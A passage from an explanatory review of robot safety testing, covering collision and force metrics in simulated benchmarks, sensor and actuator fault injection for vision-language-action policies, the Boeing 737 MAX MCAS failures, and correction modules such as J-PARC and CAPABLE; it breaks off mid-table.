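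They then added a guard that vetoes a forward step if the same step failed to move the robot earlier in the run, or if the depth camera shows an obstacle within 5 cm of where the robot's body would end up. After a veto, the guard looks for a clear direction and turns the agent that way. With sliding off, the guard removed 62 to 98 percent of collision steps across five agents and raised their success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. With sliding on, success barely changed, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

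So removing contact can raise success, at least where a collision stops the agent. Most of the gain came from runs in which an unguarded agent had got stuck pushing against an obstacle. For one agent, ETP-R1, Pham and colleagues tested the two halves of the guard separately. Remembering blocked steps, which kept the agent from repeating a move that had already failed, produced the whole gain in success but no additional collision-free successes. The depth check alone added 10 points of collision-free success but only 2.4 points of success overall.

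### How the counting changes the result

The share of unsafe successes in SafeVLA-Bench depends heavily on the 200-newton force ceiling. At that ceiling, an average of 45.9 percent of kitchen successes were unsafe, compared with 71.1 percent at 100 newtons and 25.5 percent at 500 newtons. There is no natural value for the ceiling. The limit for a person's clamped hand is 140 newtons, but there is no particular reason to apply a human limit to a cupboard door.

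Fan and colleagues argue that rankings are more robust than absolute rates. Across moderate changes to the limits, the best policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. But in 33 of the 90, the new limit changed no scores, so the ranking could not have changed. The best policy stayed the same in 39 of the other 57. With the 500-newton ceiling, the policy with the highest share of safe runs lost its sole lead in all five sets of tasks. A developer choosing between two policies should therefore check whether their order holds at several limits.

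Brief spikes in force add to the uncertainty. If a force must stay above 200 newtons for two consecutive steps to count, 64 percent of the force violations on LIBERO disappear, along with 30 percent of those in the kitchen. Between 26 and 46 percent of kitchen successes, depending on the policy, still count as unsafe. If the short spikes are real, they should be counted, since a hard knock can break a glass in a few milliseconds. But the physics engine calculates contact only once per step, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of its peaks is partly an artefact. Displacement and tilt are probably more reliable measures, because they depend on where objects end up.

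*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) scored policies in the same two simulators but allowed much longer contacts, with a tolerance of 20 frames, or one second, for contact that its rules forbid. A 50-millisecond blow could therefore be the worst event of a run in SafeVLA-Bench but not count in SafeManip.

Testers also have to decide whether one long contact is one event or many. VLN-SAFE reports both the number of steps that hit something and the number of separate collisions, counting an unbroken series of such steps as one collision. For an agent called CMA, with sliding off, the guard cut collision steps from 299.8 to 6.3 per run, but separate collisions rose from 3.63 to 5.78 because the guard broke long presses into several short contacts. The number of collision steps matters more if a robot could trap someone against a wall, while the number of separate collisions matters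 more if it could repeatedly knock a shelf of glasses.

A test can miss most collisions because of how it defines them. VLN-SAFE counts a collision whenever the simulator has to shorten a commanded step, but some developers infer one from the agent failing to move. The second method can miss a collision when the agent slides along a wall, because the agent is still moving. When the simulator allowed sliding, this method missed 78 to 88 percent of the runs that contained a collision.

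A robot that does very little also scores well on violations per run, since it has few chances to break a rule. Huang and colleagues therefore divide violations by the number of times a rule applied, such as at each grasp or release. Across three versions of one model, GR00T N1.5, that differed only in training, success rose from 17.8 to 54.7 percent, but violations stayed at about 5 per 100 times a rule applied. This agrees with the kitchen results in SafeVLA-Bench, although the rules differ.

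A benchmark that stops recording as soon as a robot succeeds can also miss failures that happen just afterwards. If a robot drops an orange onto a plate from too high, the benchmark may register success just before the orange bounces off. To catch such cases, Luo and colleagues keep the simulation running for five seconds after each success, with the robot held still.

None of these choices makes up for the absence of people. SafeVLA-Bench has nobody in its scenes, and VLN-SAFE has no moving people and no data on force. A rule about keeping half a metre from a person could not be tested in SafeVLA-Bench, and could be tested only to a limited extent in VLN-SAFE. Pham and colleagues point to other navigation benchmarks, HA-VLN and AdaVLN, that include moving people and report contact with them.

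### Whether useful work requires contact

A robot can't do housework without touching things. A gripper has to hold the can, and a finger has to press the microwave button, so a test that counted every touch would penalize robots for doing their job. Luo and colleagues instead look at which objects touch and how. The gripper may hold a dumbbell, for example, but the robot has to carry it well clear of a pair of glasses.

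Fan and colleagues switch off any clause that the robot has to break to complete its task. Putting a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting it by about 60 degrees, so the tilt clause doesn't apply to that task. But the exemption covers the whole run, so a robot could also tilt the bottle carelessly on the way to the rack without penalty.

Much of the remaining contact looks avoidable. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 runs of one policy, π0.5, on ten tabletop tasks. In 202 runs it completed the task unsafely, nearly always because it pushed another object more than 5 millimetres. For 170 of these, the policy also completed the task safely from the same starting arrangement. Fan and colleagues then trained it to prefer its own safe runs. Averaged over three rounds of training, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, while its success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

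For comparison, Huang and colleagues also applied their rules to recordings of people operating the robots by remote control. In the kitchen tasks, people broke 0.73 percent of the rules that applied and the policies broke 6.6 percent. This gap is somewhat larger than the real difference in care, because the human recordings include only successful runs, while the policies' figure includes failed runs, which contain more violations.

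The objection is harder to dismiss for a few tasks. When robots moved an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy in SafeVLA-Bench broke at least one of the eight clauses. Perhaps the arm can't reach into that drawer without pressing hard on something, or perhaps all nine policies learned the same mistake from similar training data. Fan and colleagues leave the question open, but scoring human operators on the task with the same clauses would help answer it.

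## Testing with faulty sensors

The robots in the previous section broke safety rules while all their sensors were working. Testers use a technique called fault injection to find out what happens when a sensor malfunctions. They corrupt its readings on purpose and watch how the whole system responds. They mostly do this in simulation, where a robot arm can hit a cupboard without damaging anything.

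### Kinds of sensor fault

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults into wrong values, wrong timing and missing information. In the table, $x_t$ is the reading a fault-free sensor would give at time $t$, and $y_t$ is the reading the tester substitutes for it.

| Fault | Example | How to inject it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A distance reading jitters by a centimetre | $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with a new random $\varepsilon_t$ at each step |
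| Bias drift | A gyroscope slowly starts to report a turn that isn't happening | $y_t = x_t + b_t$, with $b_t$ growing over time |
| Wrong scale | A force sensor reports half the true force | $y_t = k\,x_t$ |
| Stuck value | A camera keeps sending the same frame | $y_t = x_{t_0}$ from time $t_0$ onwards |
| Dropout | A cable comes loose and the image goes black | $y_t$ is blank or zero |
| Delay | Images arrive half a second late | $y_t = x_{t-d}$ |
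| Shifted mounting | Someone knocks the camera out of line | Move the simulated sensor and let it measure from there |

A shifted mounting fits none of the three groups, because the sensor still measures correctly, only from the wrong place.

Windmann and colleagues used the faults they classified to test forecasting models on recordings from sources such as a wind turbine and an air quality station. The classification also applies to robots, but the size of the errors doesn't, because recordings lack a robot's feedback loop. The researchers chose the strength of each fault to make results comparable, not to match how often or how badly sensors fail in the field. The robot experiments below are limited in the same way, as they show what a fault does once it has happened but little about how likely it is.

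### Faults that the camera can and cannot see

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated robot's hardware and setup in eleven ways while leaving the LIBERO tabletop tasks unchanged. They tested nine vision-language-action (VLA) models at five levels of severity, in 881,500 runs.

An observable fault changes at least one camera image even when the arm and the objects stay still. A latent fault changes no images under those conditions and affects the policy only through the arm's motion or its reported position. Twisting the camera is an observable fault. An error in the calibration between camera and arm is latent because the first image is the same as in a normal run, but the arm then carries out every command 2 to 25 degrees off the intended direction.

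The fault in the earlier kitchen example, a camera twisted by two degrees, belongs to the mildest level, where average success across all eleven changes fell only from 93.2 to 91.4 percent. A VLA model might therefore cope with that fault, perhaps because the gripper and the pan appear in the same shifted image. At the harshest level, success fell to 50.9 percent.

The table gives success rates for three of the models, averaged over the five levels.

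| Fault | Type | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Scene camera twisted | Observable | 70.1% | 86.7% | 32.9% |
| Scene camera moved | Observable | 59.0% | 78.7% | 29.5% |
| Wrist camera shifted | Observable | 73.0% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration wrong | Latent | 67.3% | 66.3% | 96.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | Latent | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.7% |

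OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT, but its developers trained it further on altered scenes, including altered views from the scene camera. The extra training helped a lot when the scene camera moved, but it did not help with changes to the wrist camera, which the training had not included, or with the calibration error, which does not appear in images. Cui and colleagues point out that OFT-Plus would appear robust on a benchmark that changed only the scene camera.

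X-VLA has nearly the opposite profile. It outputs the position the hand should reach, while most of the other models output a small displacement from the current position. If a calibration error sends the hand off course, the target doesn't change, so the next command still directs the hand toward it. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that this explains X-VLA's profile, but its training data also differs from that of the other models. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found another such trade-off on 18 of these faulty setups. Control programs written by language models kept working under faults that left the camera in place, while a trained VLA model kept working when the camera moved.

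A fault can also make a task impossible, in which case failure can't be used to judge the policy. To check whether the calibration error did this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to each command. The replays succeeded about as often as they did without the fault, so a controller that corrected for the error could have done the tasks.

The good result in the last row of the table depends on where the testers added the noise. They added it only to the copy of the hand position that the policy receives, while the low-level controller kept using the true position. OpenVLA-OFT performed no worse even when they corrupted that copy completely, which suggests that it locates the arm from the images. When they added the same noise to the controller's estimate of the position, success fell from 96 to 47 percent at a noise level of 2 cm. A real encoder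 fault would affect both the policy's input and the controller's estimate, so a tester who corrupts only the policy's input could pass a robot that would fail about half its tasks.

### Black images and frozen images

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two ways a camera can fail. In a blackout, the policy receives an all-black image. In a freeze, it keeps receiving the image from the moment the fault began, while the robot and the objects continue to move. The simulated robot had a scene camera that viewed the tabletop and a wrist camera near the gripper, and only one failed at a time. The researchers trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T, each with and without proprioception. The table shows how often each version completed its task when the fault was present from the start of the run, over 450 runs per entry.

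| Policy | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |

The wrist camera mattered more than the scene camera in every case, and neither could substitute for the other. When Suh and colleagues erased only the objects from the wrist image, the success rate fell to between 0 and 2.7 percent, even though the scene camera still showed every object.

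They then measured what the robot did to its surroundings, using one set of tasks and 150 runs per condition. These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception.

| Fault from the start | Completed the task | Disturbed other objects | Sustained high force | Exceeded a joint speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
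| Wrist black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A robot that succeeds in 21 percent of runs is about as useless as one that never succeeds, but the robot was far more dangerous with a frozen wrist image than with a black one, disturbing other objects eight times as often. An object counted as disturbed if it was unrelated to the task and stayed more than 2 cm from where it started. "Sustained high force" means more than 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second. The force figure includes the robot pressing against itself, so not all of it would have reached an object or a person.

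An outdated image can be worse than a black one because it still shows objects to reach for, and the policy can't detect that it is old. Suppose the image freezes when a can is 10 cm in front of the gripper. The policy commands a forward movement. The next image still shows the can 10 cm away, so the policy repeats the command, and the arm keeps moving until something stops it.

The recorded commands fit this explanation. With a frozen wrist image, the commands in the first second pointed in almost exactly the same direction as they would have without a fault. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, their direction was practically unrelated to the correct one. π0.5's average movement command was about the same size whether the wrist image was blacked out or frozen, so the robot was not simply moving more cautiously during a blackout.

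When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, a black image led to more dropped objects than a frozen one, although freezing was worse in other respects. With GR00T running without proprioception, the robot dropped its object in 42.7 percent of runs under blackout and 6.7 percent under freezing, perhaps because the policy keeps the gripper closed when an old image still shows an object in it. Adding proprioception cut the drop rates to 6.7 percent under blackout and 4.0 percent under freezing, a difference of 10 drops against 6 that could easily be chance.

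### When a remedy restores success but not safety

Suh and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they retrained π0.5 with one camera blacked out in a fifth of the training samples. For the version with proprioception, the success rate rose from 22 to 94 percent when the scene image was black and from 2.7 to 53 percent when it was frozen. The retrained policy also disturbed fewer objects when the scene image froze. But for the version without proprioception, training with wrist-camera blackouts raised unintended contact under a frozen wrist image from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of time steps and did not improve the success rate.

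The second remedy needs no retraining. A simple check detects any image that is entirely black or exactly repeats the previous one, and replaces the model's internal representation of that image with an average over normal images. When the scene image was black, this raised the success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of runs with disturbed objects doubled from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy treats the average as a real view and acts on it more boldly. When images were frozen from the start, the same replacement reduced both contact and disturbance. But when the wrist camera went black while the robot was already holding an object, the replacement reduced successful runs from 130 to 100 out of 150.

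A remedy that gets a disabled robot working again will also cause some extra contact. With proprioception, training against wrist-camera blackouts raised contact under a black wrist image from 1.2 to 2.2 percent of steps, but a robot without the fault had 2.5 percent on the same tasks. A remedy's contact rate therefore needs to be compared with normal operation as well as with the disabled robot.

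There is little evidence from real hardware. Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 on a WidowX arm that had to put a block into a bowl, with ten trials per condition and 100 trials in all. With proprioception, it succeeded 10 times without a fault, 9 times with a black scene image, 5 times with a frozen scene image, and never with either wrist fault. Two of the nine successes with a black scene image were unsafe because the arm touched something it shouldn't have. Ten trials per condition can support the claim that wrist faults are serious, but few finer distinctions. For example, the 95 percent intervals for 9 and 5 successes overlap, running from 60 to 98 percent and from 24 to 76 percent. Unlike the simulated arm, the real arm didn't consistently come closer to its joint limits under freezing.

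### Diagnosing a bad sensor from outside the policy

A robot's owner often can't retrain its policy or inspect how it works. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a separate program could find and correct faulty sensor readings before they reached the policy. They used a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. The policy depended heavily on its sensors, and a constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the gyroscope's turning rate stopped the robot from walking properly in all 16 runs.

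Ziegler and colleagues first built a simple model that imitates the policy. It predicts each joint command as a regular walking rhythm plus a correction, which is the sum of one term per sensor. The monitoring program compares the corrections with those of a healthy robot at the same point in its stride. When a correction is abnormally large, the program finds which sensor's term is pushing it in the wrong direction. The original policy still issues every command, but the program either replaces that sensor's reading with the healthy average for that point in the stride or estimates the sensor's constant error and subtracts it.

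| Repair method | Walked properly, of 640 runs |
|---|---|
| No repair | 259 |
| Diagnosis during the run | 382 |
| Diagnosis from earlier faulty runs | 429 |
| Told which sensor is faulty | 451 |

The figure of 382 is the most relevant to a working robot, because the program had to detect the fault by itself. It raised the alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty runs and in none of the 64 healthy ones, though its true false alarm rate could still be almost 6 percent. For the figure of 429, the program started with 16 recorded runs of each fault and the information that something was wrong.

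Part of the gain may come from the choice of faults. During development, Ziegler and colleagues picked some of them based on how the method did in preliminary tests. Diagnosis from earlier runs raised proper walking from 32 to 76 percent on those faults, and from 47 to 60 percent on the rest. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to how the method would do on a fault that nobody selected.

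The online version also couldn't raise an alarm until about 5.5 seconds into a run. With repair, 221 runs still ended before their 20 seconds were up, compared with 267 without it. All these tests used one policy in simulation and one faulty sensor at a time. Separately fitted versions helped two other simulated robots, but nobody has yet tried the method on hardware or on a VLA model.

Imitating the policy accurately wasn't enough for a good diagnosis. A second imitation, built from decision trees, predicted the healthy policy's commands as well as the first did, but it identified only 5 of 37 faults, while the first identified 27. Repairs based on the second imitation gave no clear improvement over doing nothing.

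### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, neither involving AI, show how much damage one faulty sensor can do when its readings control a powerful actuator. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor for that angle on each side, but wrong data from just one could activate MCAS. The US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), lists this as the first safety issue.

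In both accidents, which killed 346 people in total, the left sensor read far too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, puts the difference between the two sensors at about 20 degrees on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and about 59 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS forced the nose down, and if the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS started again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

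Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, reported in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the Lion Air sensor was a replacement, misaligned by about 21 degrees. The installation test should have revealed the error, but the investigators could not establish that the engineer had carried it out successfully. The cockpit software also did not warn that the sensors disagreed, because it displayed that warning only on aircraft with an optional extra indicator.

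Boeing had considered an unwanted MCAS activation in its hazard assessment and rated it "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rules did not require a failure mode and effects analysis or a fault tree for a hazard with that rating. KNKT argues that a failure mode and effects analysis could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, quickly trim away the remaining force, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Following FAA guidance, it assumed they would respond within three seconds. Boeing's own pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected a crew to trim out each one.

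Boeing checked the hazard rating in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a bad sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop but experienced none of the other effects of a bad reading. On the real flights, the bad reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these combined effects would affect pilots. KNKT adds that the simulator tests covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed. NTSB reports that pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, and that the rating stayed the same.

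The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but he began to use the electric trim only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for ten seconds. Later the first officer pulled with a force equal to the weight of about 46 kilograms, but the aircraft kept descending. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. The pilots' response worked as a safeguard on one flight and failed on the next, so a hazard assessment that relies on people to handle a fault needs evidence of how often they succeed.

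The investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. NTSB (2023) objected that Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 paid too little attention to human performance. Either way, Boeing's test started too late in the chain of events. A robot test that relies on an operator to press a stop button should begin by corrupting the sensor, so that the operator faces the same misleading displays and competing alarms as in a real failure.

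Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the redesigned MCAS switches off if its two sensors disagree. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but detecting it is enough here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

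## Testing with faulty actuators

A robot with perfect sensors can still move wrongly if a motor, gearbox or gripper is faulty. The policy locates the pan correctly and sends a sensible command, but the arm does something else. Comparing two sensors, as the redesigned MCAS does, would not reveal the cause, because both would be right. Testers therefore damage the simulated machine, or occasionally a real one, and record what it does.

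### Kinds of actuator fault

The table lists common actuator faults. Their onsets mostly follow the failure list in FailBench, the simulator in which Nguyen and colleagues had a robot arm drop blocks onto a table.

| Fault | Example | Usual onset | How to inject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of torque | A motor's electronics fail and the joint swings freely | Sudden | Set the joint's torque to zero |
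| Locked joint | A broken gear jams | Sudden | Fix the joint at its current angle |
| Limited range | A bent part blocks half the joint's travel | Sudden | Narrow the joint's limits |
| Weakened torque | A motor overheats | Gradual | Multiply the torque by a number between 0 and 1 |
| Added friction | Lubricant dries out | Gradual | Raise the joint's friction |
| Looseness | Worn gears leave some play | Gradual | Reduce the joint's damping and control |
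| Delay | A busy network holds up commands | Gradual | Apply each command some steps late |
| Gripper slip | Oil gets on the fingers | Either | Weaken the grip or release the object |
| Power loss | A battery connector comes loose | Sudden | Cut the torque in every joint at once |

Two faults in the same joint can have opposite effects. A raised arm falls if its shoulder joint loses torque, but stays up if the joint jams, although the policy can no longer control it properly. A fault can also affect distant parts of the machine. *FT-WBC* (2026), a paper on legged robots that carry an arm, explains that a failed leg motor affects what the arm can do, because the robot adjusts its posture to extend the arm's reach.

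Most of these faults can be mild or severe, and temporary or permanent. FailBench has four degrees of severity, from minor to critical, and can end a fault after a set time. Researchers often choose a severity that makes their experiment informative. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) cut a simulated motor's power from 200 to 100 and adjusted its faults in preliminary runs so that the task became hard but remained solvable. As with the sensor faults, such settings don't show how badly parts fail in real use.

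### Injecting the fault

The tester first chooses a fault, its severity and the moment it starts, and then changes the simulated mechanism. Changing only the command is not enough, as the example of a weakened motor shows. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, simulate this fault on a 68-kilogram four-legged robot by scaling the torque that a joint's controller produces:

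$$\tau = k\,\big[K_p\,(q_{\text{ref}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q\,\big]$$

Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the joint angle the policy commands, $q$ is the actual angle and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. $K_p$ sets how strongly the controller corrects an angle error, and $K_d$ sets how strongly it resists movement. The factor $k$ is 1 for a motor that works normally and 0 for one that produces no torque.

When the joint holds still under a load, it droops until its torque balances the load, at an error of $\tau_{\text{load}}/(k K_p)$. Gravina and colleagues use a $K_p$ of 300 newton-metres per radian. With a hypothetical load of 30 newton-metres, a healthy joint droops by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. With $k$ at 0.25, it droops by 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. Shifting the command by a fixed 17 degrees would reproduce the fault only for that load.

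During a run, FailBench's injector changes the robot's motor gains, joint constraints and other mechanical properties in MuJoCo, the underlying physics engine. It can affect one joint, several joints or the whole robot at any point in a movement.

Nguyen and colleagues plan for FailBench to cover 19 types of failure, but they name only five as currently supported: complete shutdown of a joint, a loose joint, a noisy sensor, a drifting sensor and a failed gripper. The others include locked joints, limited range, added friction and power loss. Elsewhere they describe all 19 as "currently included", so anyone planning to use the injector would need to check the code.

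Next, the tester runs the task with and without the fault, using the same starting arrangement and random seed. Otherwise, the tester could blame the fault for failures that would have happened anyway. A tester comparing controllers also needs to give each one the same fault. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) tests several drone controllers with the same motor failing, so that none faces an easier failure than the others.

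Real machines never repeat a run exactly, so *FactoryBench* (2026) pairs each fault-free run with a closely matched faulty one. Its recordings come from two industrial arms, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10. For each fault-free run, the team repeated the task three to five times with the same object position, load and scripted path, and injected the fault at a fixed moment. They kept the repeat whose movements before the fault best matched the original.

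Finally, the tester records whether the robot completed the task and what happened physically, including contact forces, dropped objects and where the arm came to rest. FailBench logs the position and force of each contact. Most of the experiments below recorded only task success.

### A vision-language-action model with a broken joint

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), Jo, Kwon and colleagues injected faults into a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm. Two VLA models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, controlled the arm in 40 LIBERO tasks. The researchers locked one joint for the whole run, narrowed its range to 3 or 5 percent of normal, or multiplied its friction by 150, 200 or 300. They ran each task 50 times, giving 2,000 runs for each joint and fault setting.

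Without a fault, π0.5 completed 96.6 percent of its runs. With one joint locked, it averaged 48.4 percent, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.8 to 42.3 percent. The table gives π0.5's success rate when each joint is locked, with and without J-PARC, a correction module that Jo and colleagues added to the model. Joints are numbered from the base to the wrist.

| Faulty joint | Locked | Locked, with J-PARC | Friction × 300 | Friction × 300, with J-PARC |
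|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

Jo and colleagues attribute the differences to how much the tasks use each joint and how far that joint moves the hand. The average counts every joint equally, but real joints are unlikely to fail equally often. If the joints near the base fail more often because they carry more of the arm's weight, the average is too optimistic.

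Friction doesn't put any position out of reach, so Jo and colleagues argue that the tasks stayed feasible and that the model failed because the arm no longer responded to commands as expected. The results for joint 1 support this. The model never succeeded with that joint locked, but it completed 64.3 percent of runs at 150 times normal friction and 34.0 percent at 300 times.

The argument is weaker for the wrist joints (4, 5 and 6). When one of them had added friction, the success rate was about the same at 150 times normal friction as at 300 times, and close to the rate with a locked joint. The friction may have nearly frozen these joints, which may have made some tasks impossible. Jo and colleagues don't report another controller completing the tasks under the same friction.

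### Why the errors build up

Suppose the policy commands eight steps of 1 cm toward a can, and a locked joint makes the hand drift 2 mm sideways on each step. When the policy next receives an image, the hand is 1.6 cm off course. The policy can correct its aim from there, but the arm is now in a posture that was probably rare in the training data, and the locked joint will distort the next eight steps too.

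Jo and colleagues locked a joint for part of a run, then released it and let the model π0.5 continue with a working arm. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the model completed the task. A test that injects a brief fault and checks for recovery could therefore miss the effects of a longer one.

Training against noisy commands didn't help. The RobustVLA training method exposes a model to disturbances, including noise in its actions. A version of π0.5 trained this way averaged 47.5 percent with a locked joint, slightly worse than the ordinary version. Jo and colleagues found that action noise and locked joints put the robot in clearly different states. A likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out from one step to the next, whereas a locked joint keeps distorting the motion in related ways.

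Knowing which joint had failed wasn't enough either. Jo and colleagues tested a conventional method, constrained inverse kinematics, with the locked joint specified. At each step, it calculated how the remaining joints could bring the hand closest to the model's target position. Average success was 46.8 percent, again slightly below that of the uncorrected model. They explain that the method reduces the error at each step but doesn't account for earlier steps or for which arm postures the model can handle, so small errors and unfamiliar postures can still lead the arm away from the path the model learned.

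J-PARC is instead meant to keep the hand near that path. Jo and colleagues made pairs of training runs from the same starting arrangement, one with a healthy arm and one with a locked joint. Wherever the faulty arm's hand was more than 2 cm from the next point on the healthy path, they calculated a command that would steer it back. Otherwise, they kept the model's command. They trained J-PARC to predict these corrections from the model's commands and the arm's recent movements. A separate part of the module uses the last few joint movements to identify which joint, if any, is faulty. J-PARC doesn't change the original model or its commands for rotating the hand and closing the gripper.

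With J-PARC, π0.5's average success with a locked joint rose from 48.4 to 55.2 percent, and its success without a fault stayed about the same. Joints 0 and 2 account for most of the gain. J-PARC was trained only on locked joints but also improved performance under friction, which shows some ability to handle new faults. On the five joints used for training, average success rose from 66.7 to 76.2 percent, but a version without the diagnosis or the history reached 71.1 percent, so diagnosing the faulty joint explains only part of the benefit.

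### Learning what each joint can still do

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) also corrects the commands of an unchanged VLA model, OpenVLA-OFT. Its module, also called CAPABLE, compares how far each joint was supposed to move with how far it did, and combines this with the arm's geometry to estimate which hand movements are still possible. It then learns which corrections to make by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task. It doesn't need healthy reference paths or labels for the faulty joint. Each correction can change a command by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

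CAPABLE uses the same network to interpret the history of each of the seven joints separately, so what it learns from a stalled wrist can help it recognise a stalled shoulder. To test this, Khoshnazar and colleagues trained it with locks on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 and then injected faults into joint 2. The comparison module in the table had the same training and almost the same number of parameters, but processed all the joints together.

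| Fault in joint 2 | No correction | Comparison module | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked from the start | 24.8% | 41.9% | 59.3% |
| Locked partway through | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| Added damping | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Added friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Weakened torque | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Limited range | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

CAPABLE improved on the uncorrected model for every fault, but the comparison module did better than CAPABLE with weakened torque and limited range. Khoshnazar and colleagues suggest that these two faults look different from the locked joints used in training. A weak motor still moves the joint part of the way, and a joint with limited range works normally until it reaches the limit. A tester who tried only locked joints would have missed this weakness.

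Without correction, the model succeeded about twice as often when the joint locked partway through the task as when it was locked from the start. Late faults aren't necessarily safer, though, because the arm may already be carrying something when they occur.

J-PARC's 55.2 percent and CAPABLE's 59.3 percent come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two modules. J-PARC's figure is an average over seven joints and 40 tasks with π0.5, while CAPABLE's is for one joint and 28 tasks with OpenVLA-OFT. Khoshnazar and colleagues dropped 12 tasks in which the healthy model was unreliable or the training faults left no usable room for improvement. They didn't test J-PARC because it had no peer-reviewed validation or public code.

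In the earlier experiment, Jo and colleagues had a success rate of zero with joint 1 locked, and they wrote that faults in that joint often make tasks infeasible. In a separate test on eight LIBERO tasks, CAPABLE succeeded in 56.2 percent of runs with joint 1 locked, although it had never trained with a fault in that joint. Unless the two teams locked the joint in different positions, at least some of Jo and colleagues' failures were due to the policy, not to impossible tasks.

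As with the remedies for camera faults, higher success rates could come with more unwanted contact, but neither team reported contact forces or whether the robot disturbed objects. The usual alternative is to stop the robot when it detects a fault, which needs separate tests.

### What a matched baseline shows

When a robot with a new kind of planner drops a block, the planner may have caused the failure, or the block may have been too slippery for any planner to succeed. Testing a second planner on the same runs, as a matched baseline, helps separate these explanations.

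In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) compared Llama-3, an open-weight language model from 2024, with a fixed script. Both planned how a simulated arm should pick up a red block and put it in a target zone, using commands such as "move", "grip" and "release". Both used the same arm, controller, starting positions and random seeds. The language model wrote its plan as structured text, which a program checked before the arm moved. The script passed its plan directly to the controller.

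| Injected fault | Runs per planner | Script succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated position of the block | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gripper slip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Hand sent beyond its reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated position and gripper slip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted text of the plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |

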